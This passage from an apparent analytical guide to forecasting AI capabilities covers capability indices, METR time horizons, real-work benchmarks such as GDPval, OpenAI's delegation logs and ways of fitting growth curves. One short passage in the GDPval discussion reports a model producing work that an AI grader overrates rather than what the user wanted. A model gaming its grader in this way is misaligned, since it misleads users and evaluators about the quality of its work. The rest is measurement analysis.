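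The formula also shows how much a point on the ECI is worth. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, or 5.3 doublings. The 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 cover between 0.68 and 0.84 units, depending on which version of Sonnet one takes. A doubling therefore costs roughly 4.5 to 5.5 points. Epoch AI says it was about 5 when the index came out, and Naam reports the same rule for the 80% horizon. One rule can serve for both horizons as long as the 80% horizon stays a constant fraction of the 50% one. So

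new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in points ÷ 5)

At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 10 points means a horizon four times as long, and a gain of 20 points means one 16 times as long. A small error in that rate changes the result a lot. With 4.5 points per doubling, a 20-point gain means a horizon 22 times as long, and with 5.5 it means 12 times. The ECI values are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives OpenAI's o1-mini a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, and the horizon implied by the top of that interval is twice the one implied by the bottom.

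An early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview shows what can go wrong. *Over eight months of progress in two* started from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, converted the jump in the index to 2.86 doublings, and got a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR's own figure of 16 hours or more is only a lower bound, so it doesn't contradict this estimate.

The 80% horizon is a better check because it falls within the range METR can measure. If success declines with task length as in the earlier example of a system with a 16-hour horizon, a 50% horizon of 87 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 17 hours. Naam puts METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The conversion therefore seems to have overestimated the horizon about fourfold, unless Mythos Preview's success declines much more gradually than in that example.

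One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues fitted their line to models with horizons of a few hours at most. Another possibility is that the index and the horizon share a measurement error, which Lewis suggests might explain why both appeared to accelerate in 2024. If they do, the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Which tests and models go in

Two models with opposite strengths can get the same index score. Suppose model A has a capability of 3 in mathematics and 1 in coding, model B has the reverse, and every test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. A scores 73% on mathematics tests and 27% on coding tests, and B scores 27% and 73%. With equal numbers of each kind of test, both models get an index value of 2, which predicts a score of 50% for both on every test.

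With four mathematics tests for every coding test, A's value rises to 2.57 and B's falls to 1.43, although neither model has changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. They also think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Anthropic has its own index, usually called AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's most closely because he thinks coding and agentic skills matter more for AI speeding up its own development. Someone worried about a different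 risk might reasonably prefer Epoch AI's index, or neither.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which models are included. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and used the company's index to compare Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

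METR warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Outsiders also can't check the calculation properly, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes its code. A company's internal index may give earlier warning, but a public one is much better for forecasts that have to be scored later.

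### Is there a general factor?

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. Alfour rejects the comparison in the title of his essay, *There is no IQ for AI*. Researchers usually examine the question with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second mix that captures the most of what remains. If every pair of tests in a set of ten had a correlation of 0.6, the first mix would capture 64% of the variation.

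Greg Burnham ran this analysis on almost the same data that Ho and colleagues used. They report that he found two components that explained most of the variation. The first was roughly what the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tend to be strong at coding but weak at mathematics and at tasks involving images.

The index's errors show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than the index predicts and several Claude models do worse. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, but the index was fitted to those same scores. The R² therefore shows how well one number summarizes known results, and it is weaker evidence about new tests than the comparison with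 METR's horizons.

A large first component doesn't prove that the models have a general ability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces this argument to psychologists a century ago. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's test results by a single general factor, but Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate abilities could produce the same correlations. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. This is the same correlation as in the example above, produced without a general ability.

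Progress over time can inflate the correlations further. For example, suppose each year's models are better than the last year's at everything, but mathematics and coding scores are uncorrelated among models from the same year. If many years are pooled, and differences between years account for nine times as much variation as differences within them, the correlation rises to 0.9. The first component of ten such tests would then capture 91% of the variation. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better way to tell whether strengths go together.

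The same causes can affect real models. Companies tend to train for many domains at once, and test-makers pick from a limited range of tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

These objections weaken the case for machine IQ more than the case for using an index in forecasting. If every domain improves because companies keep spending more on all of them, an index can track that improvement without measuring a real trait. It will stop tracking improvement across domains when the causes change. For example, a developer who puts next year's whole budget into coding could raise the index without improving the model's performance in biology.

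Adding people to the scale causes a different problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models. If a person beats a model on one test and loses to it on another, giving each a single score can't reproduce both results, because the formula always predicts that the one with the higher score will do better. The post therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. When a chart has a single "human level" line, the point where AI crosses it depends on which human strengths the tests happened to include.

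Dhar and colleagues want to drop the hidden trait and instead measure how success changes with difficulty. Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The ECI partly allows for this because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, but it uses only the average score within each one. Their other evidence is less convincing. They show that models rank differently on ARC's puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. That is a good reason not to treat one puzzle test as a measure of intelligence, but it is weak evidence against an index of 41 benchmarks.

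### Using an index beside a profile

An index is most useful for comparing models released years apart and for noticing that overall progress has sped up or slowed down. It can also give a first estimate of a model's ability in a domain where nobody has tested it. Suppose the index predicts that a model will score 50% on a cybersecurity test, and its past predictions for that test have typically missed by 15 percentage points. A range of 20% to 80% is a reasonable placeholder until someone runs the test.

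A forecast about a particular harm should rely on the profile. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its domain. A system built only for biology could therefore be dangerous even with an ECI well below that of an ordinary chatbot.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which make it easier to show overall and domain-specific performance together. It scales them to match the general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an ECI of 160. The forecaster can plot the general index as one line and show each domain as a distance above or below it. A domain index may use as few as two benchmarks, though, so a single unusual test could cause a gap of a few points. The forecaster should check the individual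 benchmark scores before giving such a gap much weight.

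## Checking measures against real work

Every score in a profile or an index comes from tasks prepared for a test. Lee points out that real jobs are messier. One task usually depends on others, people have to consult each other, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. A system can therefore do much better on tests than at work. The real-world gap is the difference between its success on benchmark tasks and on comparable tasks in an actual job.

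Maintainers of open-source software projects rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, often because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. At that rate, a model whose code passes the tests 60% of the time would produce acceptable code about 30% of the time. There is no reason to expect the same correction in law or laboratory biology, so forecasters need evidence from each domain.

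### Samples of paid work

One approach is to give AI systems jobs that professionals have already done and compare the results. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The tasks cover 44 occupations and typically take an expert about seven hours.

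A second expert from the same occupation compares the AI's work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties. In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. OpenAI's charts for the November launch of GPT-6.2 include what appears to be an internal second version of the test, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores from the two versions can't be combined into one trend unless OpenAI runs some models on both.

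The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%.

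GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on a set of freelance projects, though both are samples of paid work. Differences in the work explain much of the gap. Many of the freelance projects require video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval consists mostly of documents, slides and spreadsheets. The freelance projects also take longer, and an agent can ruin one with a single corrupt file.

The same AI can also get very different scores depending on how its work is graded. Suppose a client marks every product out of 100. Human products average 80 and the AI's average 75, each with a standard deviation of 10. The AI's product beats the human's 36% of the time. A client who accepts anything above 60 would take 93% of the AI's work, and one who insists on 85 would take 16%. GDPval's rule is closest to the direct comparison with a human's product, so a score of 50% means roughly that the AI is as good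 as the professional, not that half of its work is unusable.

Both sets of first results are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% is not a measure of current agents. Repeating such tests is slow because experts have to judge every product. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But newer models may learn to produce work that the grader overrates. Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

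### Logs of delegated work

AI companies also have records of jobs that their own staff hand to AI agents. Nobody designed these jobs as a test, and there are far more of them than experts could mark by hand. OpenAI published detailed figures in September 2026 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and a longer series in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The November report gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

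| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether an agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

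Excluding uncertain sessions can make the reported success rate misleading. If 300 of 1,000 sessions clearly succeed, 300 clearly fail and 400 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The classifier's mistakes matter most when success is rare. If it mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a reported rate of 46% corresponds to a true rate of 45%, but a reported rate of 13% corresponds to a true rate of only about 4%, because most of the apparent successes are mislabelled failures. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by having researchers check a random sample of the labels and publishing the error rates.

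The figures also differ in how much human help the agents received. According to the September report, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If an agent succeeds at 40% of tasks but needs help with more than half of those, it completes fewer than 20% alone. A forecaster who combined September's success rates with November's would be mixing assisted and unassisted work.

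The results vary widely by type of work. The November report itself gives the rates for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds three broader categories, and the Russian site iXBT adds two more types of task in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

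| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

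Some of this spread may come from task length, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing a serving system. Even so, the spread is a good reason not to apply one real-world gap to all work inside an AI company. The bottom rows matter most for forecasting fully automated AI research.

The logs contain very little of the work that researchers do themselves. OpenAI's September report sorted agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. A high success rate on delegated work is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could choose what to work on.

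An AI agent that succeeds less than half the time can still be very useful to a researcher who checks the result and tries again. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. The median researcher also said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The researchers were answering hypothetical questions about their own company's product, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their answers suggest that agents can be much more useful than their unattended success rate implies.

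Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from the chart that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take humans about nine minutes. That figure is comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies estimate human time and judge success in the same way.

### Tasks that need judgment

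A program can check whether code runs, but it is harder to score how well a model chooses worthwhile experiments. Kinniment and colleagues addressed this in METR's November 2026 update, which covers public models and skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

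According to the same article, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would actually use, since otherwise the two findings would conflict. The change is evidence of progress, but grades like these can't provide a growth rate, because nobody knows whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the step from "borderline above" to useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

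Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains their method, which they call a shadow evaluation:

1. The authors of two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions.
2. Agents got the questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days to write a paper on each.
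3. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The authors rejected both agent papers.

Two papers are a tiny sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would still fail a quarter of the time. Even with a 78% success rate, both would fail in about one in 20 such studies. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

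The logs are more informative than the verdicts. The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading them and found that the agents had proposed directions the reviewers considered impressive, but abandoned these directions because of results from poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day. AI review tools flagged many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

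Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. Both agents finished with hours left and less than half of their model budget used, and they ignored instructions about how long to explore. A better harness could enforce a schedule, but it would be less help to an agent that can't tell whether an idea failed because it was bad or because it was tested badly. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, so forecasters should look for the same study with newer models before assuming that this weakness persists.

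Agents do better when an open-ended project has a clear target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the only goal is to train a model faster. The Decoder reports that the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be added to the project. But many weren't very original, and the total gains were small.

Another option is to ask who had the ideas behind a finished product. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on later training and safety still credited only people. People are unreliable judges of where their ideas came from, but asking the same question about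 every new model would at least track a skill that most benchmarks don't measure.

### Outcome studies

An outcome study measures what people achieve with AI, which is often closer to the harm or benefit that a forecaster cares about. A randomized study can also separate the effect of AI from the ability of the people who choose to use it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect.

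On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models slightly reducing the chance of success and with them more than doubling it. It is evidence against the idea that models with strong scores on biology tests had already turned novices into competent lab workers. But those models came out in mid-2025, and the trial can't rule out that today's models have a much bigger effect.

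METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that testers could repeat more cheaply. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

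Everyone in the pilot had an AI, so the 1.8 is the gain from one model to the next, not from having AI at all. It also counts only the hours people spent actively working. If a model runs overnight while its user sleeps, the user's time falls but the project may finish no sooner. The design's strength is that METR can give the same task to new people with each new model, while a company's researchers will keep changing what they ask for.

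Gains on one task do not always reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Other work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build, is probably holding up releases. Each release may also contain more, or the benefits may take longer to appear. The study is therefore better evidence of AI's effect on the software business so far than of how well AI can program.

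OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern, though less clearly. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, not much faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. TechRadar notes that the two indices use different benchmarks. Most of the extra agent work is too recent to have affected the models OpenAI had released, so the index could still start rising faster.

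### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong about real work, and that the error is growing. For the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, he says the length implied by benchmarks is 33 times the length inside OpenAI and 41 times the length inside Google.

Naam's real-work figures of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google correspond to benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. He derived those horizons from ECI scores, not METR measurements, and a similar conversion seems to have overestimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. METR measured that horizon at 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October models were probably better than Mythos Preview, so the ratio of OpenAI's benchmark horizon to its real-work horizon may lie between 15 and 33.

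The two horizons may also be based on different people's working times. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for one of its own researchers, a job estimated at 16 minutes could take METR's testers 160. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or to 1.5-fold using METR's measured horizon. Naam correctly replies that his gaps are bigger than tenfold, but the correction would still remove most of each gap.

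A forecaster should make this correction when asking whether AI performs worse on real work than on the benchmark, because otherwise the comparison mixes two kinds of hours. To estimate how much of an OpenAI researcher's day AI can take over, the forecaster should instead keep the 16-minute figure and correct the benchmark horizon.

Ambiguous tasks affect measurements at 80% success more than at 50%. If a fifth of the requests in a log are impossible or too vague to satisfy, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. Naam allows for this by raising OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But a forecaster might reasonably count some of these failures, because working out what a vague request means is part of most jobs. METR's carefully written instructions remove that work from its tasks.

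Success rates on real work also depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. OpenAI reports success on whatever its researchers asked for that month, and it warned that some of the increase may come from changes in those requests. Suppose an agent that never improves succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of novel ones. If routine tasks went from 26% to 72% of requests, its overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%, the same increase OpenAI reported for 2–4 hour tasks.

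An agent's overall success rate can also fall while the agent improves. Suppose it improves to 70% on routine tasks and 20% on novel ones, while researchers who trust it more cut the routine share from 80% to 40%. Its overall rate would fall from 50% to 40%. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, which makes this case more plausible than the first. If so, the logs understate progress, and part of Naam's growing gap comes from people giving AI harder work.

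### Is the gap growing?

Naam bases this claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. Placing the 2–4 hour tasks at 2.8 hours and the 4–8 hour tasks at 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), and drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month, gives:

| | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
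|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The benchmark trend doubles about every four months, which would be 3.4-fold growth over the same seven months. So the gap grew 2.6-fold at 80% success but only 1.3-fold at 50%. Naam's claim that the gap is growing holds at both success rates, but "growing rapidly" is accurate only at 80%.

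The 80% row is also much less reliable. Agents never came near 80% success on tasks of two hours or more, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data. If October's success rate on 4–8 hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 36 despite the worse result. The 50% horizon would barely have changed, going from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 24. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than any extrapolation from longer tasks.

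The slow trend in the 80% row may be real. Agents could be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a steady share of short ones, perhaps because of unclear requests or broken tools.

In AI research, the gap between benchmark results and real work seems real but is probably smaller than 33-fold. If the benchmark horizon is 4 to 8.8 hours and experts are one to ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gap at OpenAI could be from 1.5-fold to 33-fold, with a geometric midpoint of about 7. A sevenfold gap equals almost three doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the benchmark rate, so a forecast that ignored it would be noticeably too early.

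### Estimating the gap in one domain

A forecaster who can arrange a small study doesn't need to rely on company logs. The following procedure, which uses invented numbers, estimates the gap for one domain.

1. Define the work and what counts as success. For an accounting domain this might be "close a small company's monthly books so that its accountant signs them off without changes".

2. Draw the jobs at random from finished work, including jobs that nobody would currently give to an AI. Sixty is a workable number. Ask the people who normally do the work how long each job took them, and keep the jobs private so that later models can't train on them.

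3. Pick a benchmark with tasks of similar length, and run the same model on both sets with the same tools, budget and number of attempts. Suppose it succeeds at 80% of the benchmark tasks, which take people about four hours.

4. Have the people who would use the results grade them without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work. Mixing in some human work also shows how often a professional would fail by the same standard. If graders reject 15% of the human work, the AI's target should be 85%, not 100%. Suppose they accept 27 of the AI's 60 jobs, or 45%. The 95% range for a sample of this size is about 32% to 58%.

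5. Express the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gap in percentage points has to shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%, and log-odds avoid this. For the example, the calculation is

   benchmark: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39  
   real work: ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = −0.20  
   gap: 1.39 − (−0.20) = 1.59, with a range from about 1.1 to 2.1

6. Convert the gap into task length if the forecast uses time horizons. Dividing it by β, the slope of METR's curve, gives a number of doublings. With β at 0.59, 1.59 becomes 2.7 doublings, so the real-work horizon is about a sixth of the benchmark one. The range runs from about a quarter to a twelfth.

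7. Widen the range for errors that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Count all the uncertain outcomes as failures, then as successes, and keep both results. If the benchmark's human times come from generalists and the job times come from experts, time a few people from each group on the same jobs. Until someone does this, the range should include the possible difference in speed.

8. Repeat the study with each important new model, using the same jobs plus some new ones. The old jobs show whether the gap has changed, and the new ones show whether the old jobs have leaked into training. With 60 jobs, a change in success from 45% to 55% is well within chance, so two studies a few months apart may not reveal a trend.

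The right test depends on the risk. For misuse, the forecaster should allow the AI as many attempts as an attacker could make, which may make the gap much smaller. Testers can't sample real break-ins, but they can build a copy of a company's network and pay defenders to watch it. In laboratory biology, they should compare people with and without the AI, since a novice has to carry out the steps by hand. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and harmless tasks would be more useful than another biology exam.

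For a domain with no studies, the forecaster has to use the estimated gap from the most similar domain and widen the range around it. Someone with a good estimate for accounting might use it for tax work, where the documents and the standard for success are much the same. Using it for negotiation would be little better than guessing, and the range should include the possibility that the benchmark predicts almost nothing about performance on the job.

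## Fitting capability curves over time

After measuring several AI models in one domain and on one scale, a forecaster can plot the results against time and fit a curve. The slope gives the rate of progress, and extending the curve gives a forecast. Analysts with similar measurements still disagree about how fast AI is improving, mostly because they include different models and choose different curve shapes and starting dates.

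### Choosing the models and dates

Many charts of AI progress plot only the models that set a new record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this method and three others: plotting the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plotting the best score available on each day, and plotting daily scores taken from straight lines drawn between records. The last method helps because more frequent releases alone can otherwise make progress look faster.

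Fitting a curve to record scores also favours lucky measurements. Suppose ten equally good models come out and each index score is typically off by one point. The top scorer will look about 1.5 points better than it is. If the frontier normally rises 15 points a year, that error equals about five weeks of progress. Plotting every main release avoids this, but the curve then describes typical flagship models rather than the best one available.

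The right data series depends on the risk being forecast. Most criminals can only use models that are already public, so a misuse forecast should usually rely on public models and their release dates. A forecast about AI speeding up AI research needs a company's best internal model and the date it finished training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

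Release dates can also distort the slope. Suppose that over 24 months, a company gradually cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to two. The models it finishes in that period then come out over 20 months, so progress looks 20% faster than it was.

### Keeping the measurements comparable

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public records but became an audit of those records. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026.

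There was too little data to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, because only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. For now, most public series therefore have to plot capability against calendar time, which shows how fast it rose but not what drove the increase.

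Most of the quantitative evidence also came from one source, METR's January 2026 task suite, which supplied 52 of the 71 results (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. Costa chose the systems partly for the data they offered, so the percentages don't describe AI testing as a whole. Even so, a mistake at METR could affect many forecasts.

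In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If it affected only the newest model, an 89-day doubling time, measured from the first model to the last, would rise to about 93 days in a two-year series and about 106 days in a six-month series. After a correction, a forecaster should therefore replace all the old values instead of adding new ones to the end.

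Changing the tasks can matter more. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original task suite and the January one. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, progress that doubles every 107 days on the old suite would double every 89 days on the new one. Joining the two sets of values without adjusting them could therefore make the change of tasks look like an acceleration.

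Costa made the same comparison for six models that had taken both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope ranged from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on how he transformed the percentages. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 models with results on both tests. Testers who revise a benchmark should therefore rerun many old models, both weak and strong. In January, METR didn't re-estimate any models from before 2023, so its trend since 2019 has to combine both suites.

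### Four shapes

Most forecasts use one of four kinds of curve. Here h is the time horizon and t is time:

- **Exponential:** h = h₀ × 2^(t/T). The horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, for as long as the trend lasts.
- **Logistic:** h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))). This is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of L. The horizon grows at a rate of about k at first and reaches half the ceiling at time m.
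- **Faster than exponential:** the doubling time itself shrinks. In one simple version, each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the last one took, so n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).
- **Trend with a break:** log₂ h = a + bt until time s, and a + bt + J + c(t − s) afterwards. J is a sudden jump and c is the change in slope.

The same shapes can describe a capability index, but exponential growth in task length corresponds roughly to a straight line on the index. If the index curves upwards, task length is growing faster than exponentially.

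In the following invented example, all four curves start at a horizon of one hour and double about every four months at first. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 500 hours. In the third curve, each doubling takes 5% less time than the last. In the fourth, the doubling time falls from four months to two after the second year, with no jump in the horizon.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic | Shrinking doubling time | Break |
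|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 57 hours | 124 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 253 hours | 3,200 hours | 4,100 hours |
| 4 | 4,100 hours | 446 hours | 239,000 hours | 262,000 hours |

The curves are almost the same after one year. After two years the highest is only about twice the lowest, a much smaller spread than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. By the fourth year the difference between the curves is enormous.

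A logistic curve is hard to recognize early because its growth rate, k × (1 − h/L), has fallen by only 10% when the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The last two columns are also hard to tell apart in years 3 and 4, although they imply different futures. The curve with the shrinking doubling time reaches infinity after 80 months, so it must become inaccurate before then. The curve with the break continues at its new pace until something else changes it.

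*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and places recent models on the nearly straight part in the middle. According to the paper, a plateau isn't certain, and the aim is to find the turning point, not to forecast. But a logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling. The longest horizons were then about six hours, so a model exactly at the midpoint would imply a ceiling of about 12 hours. METR's estimates soon reached that level with Opus 4.6 and passed it with Claude Mythos Preview.

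The paper's method may be partly responsible, because it minimizes squared errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm. A 20% error for a model with a five-hour horizon is one hour, while a 100% error for a model with a four-minute horizon is only four minutes. The years when horizons were short therefore have almost no effect on the fit, even though they provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

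A fairer comparison tests how well each shape predicts results for models that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted eight shapes to the data up to a cutoff date and measured their errors over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

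For the first three, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

This is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Epoch AI chose the categories after it knew about reasoning models, and a forecaster in 2022 couldn't have drawn the second line. The break may therefore describe the 2024 change well without helping to predict the next one.

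### How far back to look

METR's published doubling times depend heavily on the starting date:

| Source and starting date | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
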